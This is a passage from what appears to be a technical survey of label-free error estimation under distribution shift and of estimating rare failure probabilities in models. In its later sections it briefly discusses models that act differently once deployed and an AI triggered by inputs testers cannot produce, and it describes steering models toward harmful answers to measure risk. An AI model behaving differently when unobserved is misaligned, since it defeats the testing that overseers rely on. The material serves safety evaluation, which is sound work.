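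The estimate is less precise than 1,000 photographs would suggest, because the 50 foggy ones carry half of the total weight. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights) = 1,000² ÷ 5,263 ≈ 190.

A thousand source photographs thus provide about as much information as 190 from the coast. If only five of the thousand had shown fog, they would provide about as much as 20 from the coast.

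Under label shift, each example is weighted instead by how common its class is in the new data relative to the old. In the clinic, if patients with and without influenza have the same symptoms as before, the 50% who cough imply that 50% have influenza. Influenza patients then get a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, and the others get 0.5 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.56. Errors on influenza patients rise from 1% of all patients to 5%, and errors on the others fall from 9% to 5%, for a total of 10%. Weighting the same errors by coughs gives 25.6%, so the estimate depends heavily on which kind of shift is assumed.

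Neither set of weights works under concept shift. Covariate weights also fail for inputs absent from the source data, because p(x) is zero there. For example, if the source data contains only clear and foggy photographs, reweighting them cannot estimate the error on photographs taken in snow.

Photo datasets do not usually record conditions such as fog. Developers can instead estimate importance weights with a second classifier that distinguishes source inputs from target inputs, as DISDE does. The better this classifier separates the two, the more extreme the weights become, so the method is least precise when the shift is large.

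### Thresholding the model's confidence

Most classifiers output a probability for each class, and the highest of these is the model's confidence. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that its answers at 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. On data where the model is calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy, and calculating that average requires no labels. But models calibrated on source data seldom stay calibrated under shift, and they tend to be overconfident.

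Garg and colleagues' method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), needs less than full calibration. It has three steps:

1. Score the model's answers on held-back source examples. The score can be the confidence, or the negative entropy Σ p log p, which uses the probabilities of all the classes.
2. Choose a threshold so that the share of these examples below it equals the model's error rate on them.
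3. Take the share of target examples below the same threshold as the estimated target error.

If a model makes 29 errors on 1,000 road-sign photographs, the threshold lies just above its 29 least confident answers. If 110 of 1,000 coastal photographs score below that threshold, the estimated error is 11%. The 29 least confident answers don't have to be the 29 wrong ones, because only the totals have to match. The estimate is correct only if the number of answers below the same threshold also equals the number of errors on the coastal photographs.

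The assumption held well on some shifts and poorly on others. Garg and colleagues recalibrated each model on source data, then measured the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy. On re-collected ImageNet photographs, ATC with the entropy score was off by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 6.0 for average confidence and 6.5 for a form of importance weighting.

They also used BREEDS, a benchmark that groups ImageNet's categories into broader classes and can test models on kinds of object left out of training. Across four datasets, ATC's errors ranged from 4.2 to 10.3 points on familiar kinds of object and from 6.6 to 18.3 points on new ones. Average confidence did worse on the new kinds, with errors of 21.6 to 29.9 points.

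Garg and colleagues use a simple theoretical model to study when the threshold carries over. The model has two classes and two features, one that always indicates the class and one that is only spuriously correlated with it. They prove that ATC's estimate converges to the true accuracy when only the strength of the spurious correlation changes. If the range of the reliable feature shrinks instead, ATC overestimates accuracy. Real images don't divide neatly into these two kinds of features, so a developer can't easily tell which case applies.

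### Agreement between models

Checking whether two models give the same answer requires no labels. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) plotted how often pairs of neural networks agreed on target data against how often they agreed on source data, using the probit scale. When a plot of target accuracy against source accuracy fell close to a line, the agreement plot did too, and the two lines were nearly the same.

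| Shift | Accuracy line (slope, intercept) | Agreement line (slope, intercept) | R² of agreement line |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.95, −0.31 | 0.97, −0.27 | 0.993 |
| Satellite images from WILDS | 0.95, −0.16 | 0.95, −0.12 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 with artificial fog | 0.83, −0.23 | 0.87, −0.24 | 0.996 |
| Camera-trap photos from WILDS | 0.70, −0.04 | 0.41, −0.09 | 0.424 |
| Tumour slides from WILDS | 0.37, 0.05 | 0.38, 0.08 | 0.226 |

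The simpler of the two methods fits the agreement line and uses it in place of the accuracy line, which requires labels to fit. For example, a model with 84.1% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs is at 1 on the probit scale. The agreement line gives 0.972 × 1 − 0.274 = 0.698, or 75.7% accuracy on ImageNetV2, while the accuracy line gives 73.8%.

The other method, ALine-D, also uses each model's own agreement with the rest. Write z for the probit value of an accuracy or agreement rate, and let a be the slope of the agreement line. If both lines are the same, any two models satisfy

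average target z(accuracy) = target z(agreement) + a · [average source z(accuracy) − source z(agreement)].

Every term on the right-hand side can be measured without target labels. Each pair of models gives one equation, so three or more models give enough to solve for every model's target accuracy. A developer with only one model can save copies of it during training and compare those. In two such tests, the average errors were 2.2 and 3.6 points.

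ALine-D's average error was at most 2.1 points on seven of the eight shifts with a strong linear pattern, and 3.9 points on the eighth. On the tumour slides and camera-trap photographs, it was about 5 points, still less than half of ATC's error. Baek and colleagues had no explanation for why ALine-D did better than ATC on those two datasets.

They recommend checking that agreement lies on a line before trusting an estimate, and this check needs no target labels. It would have given a warning about the tumour slides, but it cannot detect every failure. In the earlier example where everyone swaps the words "cat" and "dog" overnight, every pair of models would agree exactly as often as before. The agreement line would therefore fit perfectly and predict no loss of accuracy, even though almost every answer would be wrong.

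The match between the two lines is also an observed pattern that has not been proved. For other kinds of model, such as random forests and nearest neighbours, the lines differed even when agreement was linear.

### Bounds from domain adaptation theory

An estimate can be accurate on average but too optimistic for the hospital of interest. Some researchers therefore look for an upper bound on the target error. The classical theory, developed by Shai Ben-David and colleagues in papers from 2006 and 2010, compares the model with other classifiers from a chosen family.

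Let h be the model, and let f be the member of the family with the lowest combined error on source and target. That combined error is called λ. Let D be the largest amount by which h's disagreement with any member of the family is greater on the target than on the source. The bound then takes three steps:

- Whenever h is wrong on a target input, either h disagrees with f or f is wrong too. The target error of h is therefore at most its target disagreement with f plus the target error of f.
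- The target disagreement between h and f is at most their source disagreement plus D.
- Their source disagreement is at most the source error of h plus the source error of f.

Putting these together gives

target error of h ≤ source error of h + D + λ.

Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate D, but λ depends on the target labels. In the cat-and-dog swap, every classifier that is right on the source is wrong on the target, so λ is 100%. This makes the bound correct but useless, which nobody could detect from the unlabelled images alone.

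Ben-David and colleagues' 2010 version measures the shift by the largest change, from source to target, in how often any two models in the family disagree. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, point out that the family usually contains a pair whose disagreement separates source from target almost perfectly. The bound on error is then close to or above 100%, even if the model being tested does well.

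### Disagreement discrepancy

Rosenfeld and Garg's alternative concerns only the model under test. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the model on source inputs and disagree with it on target inputs. The disagreement discrepancy Δ is the rate at which the critic and the model disagree on target inputs minus the rate at which they disagree on source inputs.

The true labels can take the critic's place in this definition. The model's disagreement with them is just its error, so

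target error = source error + Δ(model, true labels).

Nobody can compute the last term without target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that it is no larger than Δ(model, critic), which means that the true labels are no worse for the model than the critic they trained to be bad for it. With n source examples and m target examples, the following then holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

target error ≤ source error + Δ(model, critic) + √[(n + 4m) · ln(1/δ) ÷ (2nm)].

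The source error and Δ here are measured on held-back data, and the square-root term allows for sampling error. Suppose a model is wrong on 5% of source examples, and the critic disagrees with it on 3% of source inputs and 25% of target inputs, so Δ is 22 points. With 5,000 source examples, 5,000 target examples and δ = 0.01, the square-root term is 4.8 points and the bound is about 32%. That term can be the largest part of the bound when data are scarce. Some of Rosenfeld and Garg's test sets had as few as 68 examples, which adds over 18 points regardless of the critic.

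The bound depends heavily on which critics are allowed, because an unrestricted critic could agree with the model on every source input and disagree on every new one, which would push the bound towards 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg allow only linear functions of either the features that the network computes internally or its logits, the raw class scores that it converts into probabilities. They cite earlier evidence that simple functions of such features can classify well under shift. They argue that if every simple labelling that fits the source data implies a low target error, the error is more likely to be low than the true labelling is to be very complicated.

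They acknowledge that their assumption is almost the same statement as the bound, but it is one that people can reason about. They used it to predict that the bound would fail more often for networks trained with domain-adversarial training, which adjusts a network's features so that source and target inputs look alike. A critic with a high discrepancy would tell the two apart, so this training removes such critics without necessarily removing the model's errors. The bound did fail more often for these networks.

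Concept shift can also make the bound fail, because the derivation assumes that an input has the same true label in both distributions. If the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped in the target data, the pictures still have the same distribution as in the source, so every critic has a discrepancy of about zero.

### Overlap between source and target

Mishra and Liu (2025) point out in *ODD* that where source and target overlap, the critic is trained to both agree and disagree with the model on similar inputs. They argue that this makes the critic more pessimistic than necessary. They therefore train another classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs, and weight the reward for disagreeing on each target input by that classifier's estimate of the probability that the input came from the target.

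This adds the assumption that, in the overlapping region, the model's errors make up no larger a share of the target data than of the source data. The road-sign example violates this assumption if it is taken literally, because foggy photographs occur both at the coast and in the source data, and the error still rises from 2.9% to 11%. The gradual weights reduce the problem. With equal numbers of source and coastal photographs, a foggy one has a 91% probability of coming from the coast, so it keeps most of its influence.

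Mishra and Liu compared the methods on the image benchmarks Rosenfeld and Garg used and on a set of toxic comments. A prediction counts as safe if the true accuracy was at least as high as predicted. The last column covers networks with domain-adversarial training, and the other two cover all other networks.

| Method | Average gap from true accuracy | Safe predictions | Safe predictions, adversarial training |
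|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 10% | 3% |
| ATC | 6.6 points | 29% | 20% |
| Discrepancy bound, features | 28.4 points | 100% | 100% |
| ODD, features | 25.4 points | 99% | 93% |
| Discrepancy bound, logits | 15.3 points | 99% | 75% |
| ODD, logits | 11.9 points | 93% | 73% |

ATC's estimates were the closest on average, but they were too optimistic 71% of the time. That might be acceptable for a developer who wants a typical figure, but not for one who needs to rule out a dangerous error rate. ODD narrowed the gap by 3.4 points with logits but was less reliable, as about 7% of its bounds failed when δ = 0.01 should have allowed only 1%.

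### Can the training of the critic be trusted?

The number of disagreements changes in jumps, so gradient-based training cannot maximise it directly, and researchers train the critic on a smooth loss instead. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that, with more than two classes, a critic can minimise Rosenfeld and Garg's loss perfectly without maximising the discrepancy. The bound is then too low, which makes it look tighter than it should.

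The loss falls when the critic scores the model's answer further below the average of the other classes, but disagreement only requires one other class to score higher than that answer. With ten classes, this mismatch affects inputs that are between 1 and 1.8 times as common in the target as in the source. Disagreeing on these inputs would raise the discrepancy, but a critic that minimises the loss agrees with the model on them.

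Marchant and colleagues propose the loss −log(1 − s), where s is the critic's probability for the model's answer. Minimising it pushes s towards zero without constraining how the critic divides the remaining probability among the other answers. They prove that, with unlimited data and an unrestricted critic, minimising this loss also maximises the discrepancy. In almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model, it gave a larger discrepancy than the old loss.

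Even so, bounds from both losses failed more often than guaranteed at small values of δ. Rosenfeld and Garg had reported failure rates within the guaranteed limit. The difference may come partly from the models, because Marchant and colleagues' replication included domain-adversarial networks and Rosenfeld and Garg's failure-rate test did not.

Mishra and Liu's change lowers the bound by discounting disagreement in the overlap, while Marchant and colleagues' change raises it through a better search for disagreement. Which is preferable depends on the purpose, but a bound that is low because the critic missed some disagreement offers no protection against higher error.

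### Shift multiaccuracy

The classical bound is the sum of the model's source error, D and λ. Training can lower the source error, but not below that of the best classifier the developer can find. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Stavropoulos, November 2026) sharpens the bound by changing what the developer trains for, and shows that this remaining source error need not appear as a separate term.

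Define the shift multiaccuracy error M of a model h as the largest value, over every classifier f in the family, of

target disagreement between h and f − source error of f.

If M is near zero, h disagrees with each f on the target inputs at most about as often as f was wrong on the source data. So h must agree closely with classifiers that did well on the source data, but it may disagree more with those that did badly. Measuring M requires only labeled source data and unlabeled target inputs.

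The link to the target error is short. Let f be the classifier with the lowest combined error again. The target error of h is at most its target disagreement with f plus f's target error. By the definition of M, that disagreement is at most M plus f's source error. Therefore

target error of h ≤ M + λ.

Stavropoulos also shows that suitable training can reduce M to about D, which gives a bound of D + λ. If the best source error were 5%, D were 10% and λ were 12%, the classical bound would be 27% and the new one 22%. The new bound still includes the unobservable λ, so it does not help distinguish between the clinic's three explanations. The theorem shows what is possible in principle, and applying it to large networks would take further work.

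### Results by type of shift

The confidence methods above score each answer separately. Confidence optimal transport (COT), from 2023, also uses the overall mix of answers. It takes a list of labels with the same class proportions as the training data and pairs each of the model's answers with one label, so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. The average mismatch is the estimated error.

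Suppose half of a radar detector's training echoes came from ships and half from clutter, meaning reflections from waves. The detector classifies 100 new echoes, 90 as clutter and 10 as ships, each with 99% confidence. Average confidence gives an estimated error of 1%. COT assumes the same even split as in the training data, so it matches the predictions to 50 "ship" labels and 50 "clutter" labels. This pairs 40 of the "clutter" predictions with "ship" labels, at a mismatch of 0.99 each. The other 60 pairs have a mismatch of 0.01 each, so the estimated error is about 40%.

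Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) argue in *ALSA* that converting logits into probabilities discards information, since adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Their method therefore uses the logits directly. It places reference points, called anchors, among the logits of held-back source examples. Training adjusts each anchor's position, strength and reach so that the anchors' combined influence predicts whether the model's answer is right. The estimated accuracy is the average predicted chance of being right across the target data. An example far from every anchor gets the chance of a random guess.

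The assumption is that answers with similar logits are right about as often on the target data as on the source data. For each type of shift, the table gives the average, in percentage points, of the errors that Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues report.

| Type of shift | Test data | Average confidence | ATC | COT | ALSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-collected images | Two versions of CIFAR-10, ImageNetV2 | 5.5 | 2.2 | 6.3 | 2.9 |
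| Changed mix of groups | Two sets of product reviews, Waterbirds | 2.9 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| Artificial changes | Corrupted CIFAR images, altered MNIST digits | 9.8 | 6.6 | 3.5 | 4.6 |
| Different source of images | Office-31 | 38.7 | 41.6 | 11.4 | 7.8 |
| Passage of time | A network of scientific papers | 9.1 | 25.3 | 12.1 | 1.3 |

ALSA has the most consistent results, but ATC did better on re-collected images and COT did better on artificial changes. Each average covers only one to three datasets, and the comparison comes from the paper that introduced ALSA. ATC's error was 2 points in one row and 42 in another, which is a good reason not to quote a single average for any method.

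In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (November 2026), Zang, Lin and colleagues used 71 radar recordings made at hourly intervals off the Chinese coast, as the sea went from fairly calm to rough. They trained eight detectors on one recording each and estimated each detector's error on the other 70 without labels. They then used the labels to check the estimates, giving equal weight to low, medium and high true error rates.

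With two classes, the average confidence estimate was off by 32.2 points and ATC by 27.1. The detectors often made wrong predictions with high confidence, and the estimates were worst where the true error was highest, which is where operators most need a warning. An optimal-transport estimate much like COT was off by 3.8 points, and a version with a threshold by 2.2. With five classes, these two errors rose to 9.5 and 6.2 points.

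The radar results are impressive, but they rely on the assumption that class proportions stay about the same. If only 10 ships were present in the example with 100 echoes, and the detector was right every time, the transport estimate would still be 40%. A detector could therefore appear to be failing when a busy shipping lane empties at night. Zang and colleagues justify the assumption by saying they expect the clutter to change much more than the mix of targets. Each detector's 70 test recordings also included some made before its training recording, so the test did not only measure performance on later data.

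The same weakness affects other scores that reward a balanced mix of answers. Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, compared 12 label-free scores and found the most reliable was the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values of the table of predicted probabilities, rescaled to a maximum of 1. For 100 fully confident answers split evenly between two classes, the score is 1. If all 100 fall in one class, it is 0.71, and if the model gives both classes 50% every time, it is 0.5. The score remained reliable under moderate class imbalance but became less reliable when the imbalance was severe. It can rank models or datasets, but converting it to an error rate requires labelled examples of other shifts.

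Most of these methods also need a fixed list of classes. Two free-text answers from a language model can use different words and mean the same thing, so the methods would first need a rule for when answers agree. Mishra and Liu name this as an obstacle to extending their bound to large language models, along with defining what it means for two sets of prompts to overlap.

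## Estimating the probability of rare failures

The error rates in the previous section were mostly a few per cent or more, but some failures have to be far rarer. If a service answers a million queries a day and one answer in a million is dangerous, it gives one dangerous answer a day on average. Developers usually can't run the system on enough random inputs to confirm, by counting failures, that the rate is no higher than this.

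### Why counting fails

If a model's error probability is p, the chance that it passes n independent tests without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ n ≈ 3/n.

A perfect score on 10,000 test examples gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure, and someone has to check all three million answers. A single failure among them raises the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

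Software engineers faced this problem long before machine learning models were widely used. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) discusses a common requirement that airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

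They ask what a period of perfect operation says about the future. For an observer who starts with no information about the failure rate, the chance that a program runs for another t hours, after t₀ hours without a failure, is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives 50%, so a program that has run for a thousand hours without failing has an even chance of running for another thousand. An even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. Earlier evidence about the program can shorten the test, but it has to be very strong. An engineer who expects a million failure-free hours after testing for a thousand must essentially have expected a million before the test began.

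The same year, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to see one failure of a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. The expected wait is about 1.1 million years with one copy under test and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Fixing bugs during testing doesn't lower the failure rate enough. Bugs that cause frequent failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to the failure rates of six experimental programs as their bugs were removed. In one program, a developer would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target failure rate, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

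These times depend on how fast the tests run. In one favourable case that Butler and Finelli give, a system receives one input a month and processes it in a tenth of a second, so 16 days of testing would be enough. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini write that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit. They also stressed in their 1993 paper that a program's reliability holds only for a particular environment (later engineers speak of its operational profile), and that nobody knew how to convert a figure for one environment into one for another.

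### Importance sampling

The weights used in the previous section to estimate the error rate in a new population can also help estimate the probability of rare failures. In importance sampling, the tester draws inputs from a distribution in which failures are common, then corrects for this by weighting each failure. The weight is the input's frequency in the reference distribution divided by its frequency in the tester's. The sum of the failures' weights, divided by the total number of tests, is an estimate of the failure probability.

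Suppose a language model gives a dangerous answer only when three particular words all appear in the prompt. Each word appears in 1% of ordinary prompts, independently of the others, so the failure probability is one in a million. The tester instead writes prompts in which each word appears half the time. About one in eight of these prompts causes a failure, and prompts containing all three words are 50³ = 125,000 times as common as among ordinary prompts. The tester corrects for this by counting each failure as 1/125,000, which recovers the original probability, since 1/8 × 1/125,000 is one in a million. With 1,000 such prompts, the standard error is about 8% of the failure probability. Reaching the same standard error by counting failures on ordinary prompts would take about 143 million prompts.

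The tester has to know roughly which prompts cause failures. If a second set of three words causes just as many failures and the tester has left those words at 1%, almost certainly none of the 1,000 prompts will contain all three. The estimate will usually be near one in a million, half the true value. Importance sampling is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is correct, but here that is only because very rare repetitions give estimates that are far too high.

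### Activation extrapolation

Sometimes no search can find a failing input. The nonprofit Alignment Research Center gives the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a scrambling function designed so that nobody can find an input that gives a chosen output. Importance sampling would estimate the probability of any particular output as zero. But the outputs behave like random numbers, so the probability of each is easy to work out without finding an input that produces it.

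The Alignment Research Center hopes to estimate the probability of rare failures in neural networks by studying how a network's activations, its internal numbers, vary on ordinary inputs and extrapolating to values it has not observed. The Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a detector that reports a catastrophe only when 20 features of a proposed action are all too large at once. If each feature is too large 1% of the time, and the features vary independently, the probability that the detector reports a catastrophe is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small for one to appear in any practical sample. This estimate depends on the features being independent. If all 20 were always too large at the same time, the probability would be 1%.

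Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) is the Center's first working method of this kind. It estimates how often a language model will choose a given token (a word or part of a word) as the next one. The model chooses the token with the highest logit, and it computes the logits from its final activations, a list of several hundred numbers. QLD has five steps:

1. Run the model on n ordinary inputs and record the final activations for each.
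2. Rescale the activations so that their components are uncorrelated and equally variable.
3. Find the shortest list of rescaled activations that would make the model choose the target token. This gives the direction that matters most for that token.
4. Split each recorded activation into the part along this direction, a, and everything else, b.
5. Combine every a with every b, which gives n² artificial activations, and compute the share of them for which the model would choose the target.

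Suppose three inputs give the pairs (a, b) = (1, 5), (4, 2) and (2, 3), and the model chooses the target when a + b is at least 8. None of the three inputs reaches 8. Pairing any a with any b gives nine combinations, and one of them reaches 8 (4 + 5), so the estimate is 1/9. With 65,536 inputs there are about 4.3 billion combinations, enough to detect probabilities near one in a billion. The computer doesn't have to try them all, because for each b the values of a that work form a single interval.

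The estimate is right only if a and b are independent. Rescaling makes them uncorrelated, but they can still be dependent. In the example, the largest a came with the smallest b, and if a and b can never be large together, the true probability is zero.

### Experiments on small transformers

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) compared methods for estimating how likely a model is to output a given token. They tested three small transformer language models, with one, two and four layers, on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words, Spanish words or Python code. Each input token was chosen independently. For nearly every combination of model and input type, they selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They obtained the true probabilities by running each model on 2³²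 (about 4.3 billion) inputs. The methods could use only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, too few for most of the targets to appear even once in ordinary random sampling.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. The simpler one calculates how much each possible token, at each position, would raise the target's logit, then samples the helpful tokens more often. It treats positions separately, so it can miss cases where only a combination of tokens produces the target. The other can find such combinations because it takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and spending more time on inputs with a high target logit.

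The remaining two methods were QLD and a simple baseline that fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit. For a true probability p and an estimate q, Wu and Hilton scored the error as

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

A perfect estimate scores zero, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The table shows average scores over the eight input types. The "constant" column shows the score from guessing the same well-chosen number for every token, which is about the best that ordinary counting could do with this budget.

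| Model | Constant | Normal fit | QLD | Importance sampling, separate tokens | Importance sampling, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every model size. Its random-walk version had the advantage on the largest model, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. The estimates were still rough. When measured by the squared error of the logarithm, the random walk was typically off by a factor of about five on the four-layer model, compared with 14 for the constant. Results also varied by input type. On the same model, the random walk scored 0.55 for one kind of prompt and 2.30 for strings of programming names, where the constant scored 2.49.

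Many more samples improved QLD only up to a point, and it still performed worse than importance sampling. Wu and Hilton conclude that the independence assumption, not the sample size, limited QLD.

Wu and Hilton's comparison helped methods that returned zero. Their score is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first passed every method's estimates through a fitted curve, which turned zeros into small positive numbers. Fitting the curve required the true probabilities, which are unknown in practice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison with a score that allows zeros and needs no such curve. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for these tokens.

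They also tested a new method based on splitting, which expresses a tiny probability as a product of larger ones. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, can be treated as nine successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The method starts with a population of artificial activations drawn from a distribution fitted to real ones. It discards those furthest from producing the target, replaces them with slightly altered copies of the others, and repeats this until the target's logit is the highest. The estimate is the product of the shares of activations kept at each step.

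When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the splitting method did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with QLD on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, QLD did better because its errors were mostly overestimates. The choice between them therefore depends on whether a missed danger or a false alarm is worse. Both methods rely on artificial activations that may not correspond to any real input, a weakness that importance sampling doesn't have.

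The true probabilities in this benchmark are also estimates. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48%. Parulekar and Liu found this noise small compared with the methods' own errors. Checking estimates much below one in a billion would take even more computing, although the models tested are far smaller than those in public use.

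### From a small evaluation to a large deployment

A developer may have tested a few hundred queries and want to know what will happen with a hundred times as many. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) make such forecasts. They rely on the fact that a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same query can get a refusal 999 times and a harmful answer once. They call the chance of the unwanted behaviour on a given query its elicitation probability. This probability is informative even when every answer in the evaluation was harmless, because some queries were more likely than others to get a harmful answer.

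Jones and colleagues study how the highest elicitation probability grows with the number of queries. Extreme value theory suggests that, if P(n) is the level that one query in n exceeds, −ln P(n) should often follow a power law in n. Each tenfold increase in n then multiplies −ln P(n) by the same factor. Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has one above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. Two more tenfold increases shrink it to 2.67 and then to 1.78, so the highest probability among 100,000 queries should be around 10⁻¹·⁷⁸, or one in 60. The researchers fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the evaluation.

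They tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 machine-written queries for each. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes, from 100 to 1,000 queries, 72% were. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72% figure, the forecasts outside the factor of ten missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

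A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the queries instead of a trend to the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. That difference matters more for safety than the average error, because a forecast that is too low makes a system look safer than it is.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. In a smaller test, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and searched them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts of the highest probability were off by 17 percentage points on average, and were right about whether it would exceed 50% in three cases out of four.

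### The chance of a harmful answer to one query

A sample of 100 answers is too few to measure an elicitation probability of one in 10,000. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, show how common such small probabilities are. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to get around the models' safety training, and had another model judge the answers. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next word, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, it answered 74.0% of the requests harmfully at least once. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%.

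To avoid taking 10,000 samples for each request, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling on the answers instead of the inputs. They steer the model, which means adjusting its activations so that it gives harmful answers more readily, and sample answers from the steered version. Each harmful answer gets a weight equal to its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. The steered model must stay fairly close to the original, because otherwise it will produce harmful answers that the original would almost never give, and the weights will be nearly useless.

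The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison becomes less informative as the probability falls. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 give an estimate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.05% to 0.18%. Some of the study's estimates are below one in a billion, and 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check them. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, so outsiders cannot apply it to closed models.

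### When rare inputs become common

All of these estimates refer to a particular distribution of inputs. Suppose a model always fails on one kind of input and never on any other, and that kind makes up one in a million inputs from the distribution. The failure probability is then one in a million. If such inputs become 1,000 times more common, the failure probability rises to one in a thousand.

The road-sign classifier's error rate could grow by a much smaller factor. Fog appeared in 5% of its test photographs, so it could become at most 20 times as common, which would raise the error rate from 2.9% to 20%. The rarer a failure is in the reference distribution, the larger the factor by which its rate can grow. An input that occurs once in a million can become up to a million times as common.

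If a shift makes no input more than w times as common, the new failure probability is at most w times the old one. A developer who wants to keep the failure probability below one in a million after a shift that makes inputs up to 1,000 times as common must therefore show that it is below one in a billion before the shift. Showing this by counting failures would take three billion tests without a failure. No such limit applies to an attacker, who can find one failing input and send it every time.

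Angell and colleagues had a language model rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, keeping the meaning and adding no tricks. For one request about spreading hostility to foreigners, Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer was about one in eight million with the original wording and 28% with the worst rewrite. Choosing the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect, but the rewrites often changed the estimate by several orders of magnitude. A precise estimate for one wording can therefore be a poor guide to how the model responds when other people phrase the same request differently.

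Forecasts have the same limitation. Jones and colleagues assume that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution and leave the effect of a shift to later work. Angell and colleagues also successfully forecast the risk on unseen queries, but they split the rewrites at random into an evaluation set and a deployment set. A random split tests whether forecasts hold when the number of queries changes, but not when the kind of query changes, and it can put rewrites of the same request in both sets.

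The Alignment Research Center accepts that a distribution shift could make its estimates highly uninformative about what happens in practice, but still gives several reasons to want them. The first reason in its *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* is that a system may handle far more inputs in use than in training, so a failure too rare to appear in training can still happen, even without a shift.

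The Center also suggests choosing a reference distribution wide enough to give some probability to every input the model might meet. Failures that a shift could make common would then already count toward the estimate. This would include failures of a model that acts differently once deployed, if the distribution covers the inputs that trigger them. A team that searches for failures by hand or with another AI system can also treat its search procedure as a distribution over inputs. Even if the team finds no failures in a thousand attempts, a good estimate could show that the procedure has a one-in-a-billion chance of finding one.

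A third reason is that developers could train a model to lower the estimate. With importance sampling, this amounts to finding failing inputs and training on them, which developers already do. Training a model to lower an estimate from activation extrapolation could in principle reduce failures that nobody has found.

The wide distribution is the most direct answer to shift, but it makes estimation much harder. The widest distribution gives every possible input the same probability. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each 20-token input then has a probability of about 10⁻⁹⁴, and realistic text makes up a negligible share of possible inputs. The experiments so far have checked estimates down to about 10⁻⁹. The Center concedes that an AI system might also recognise a future input that the testers could not produce, such as the solution to a cryptographic puzzle, and that these methods would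 then miss the failure.

### Recognising a failure

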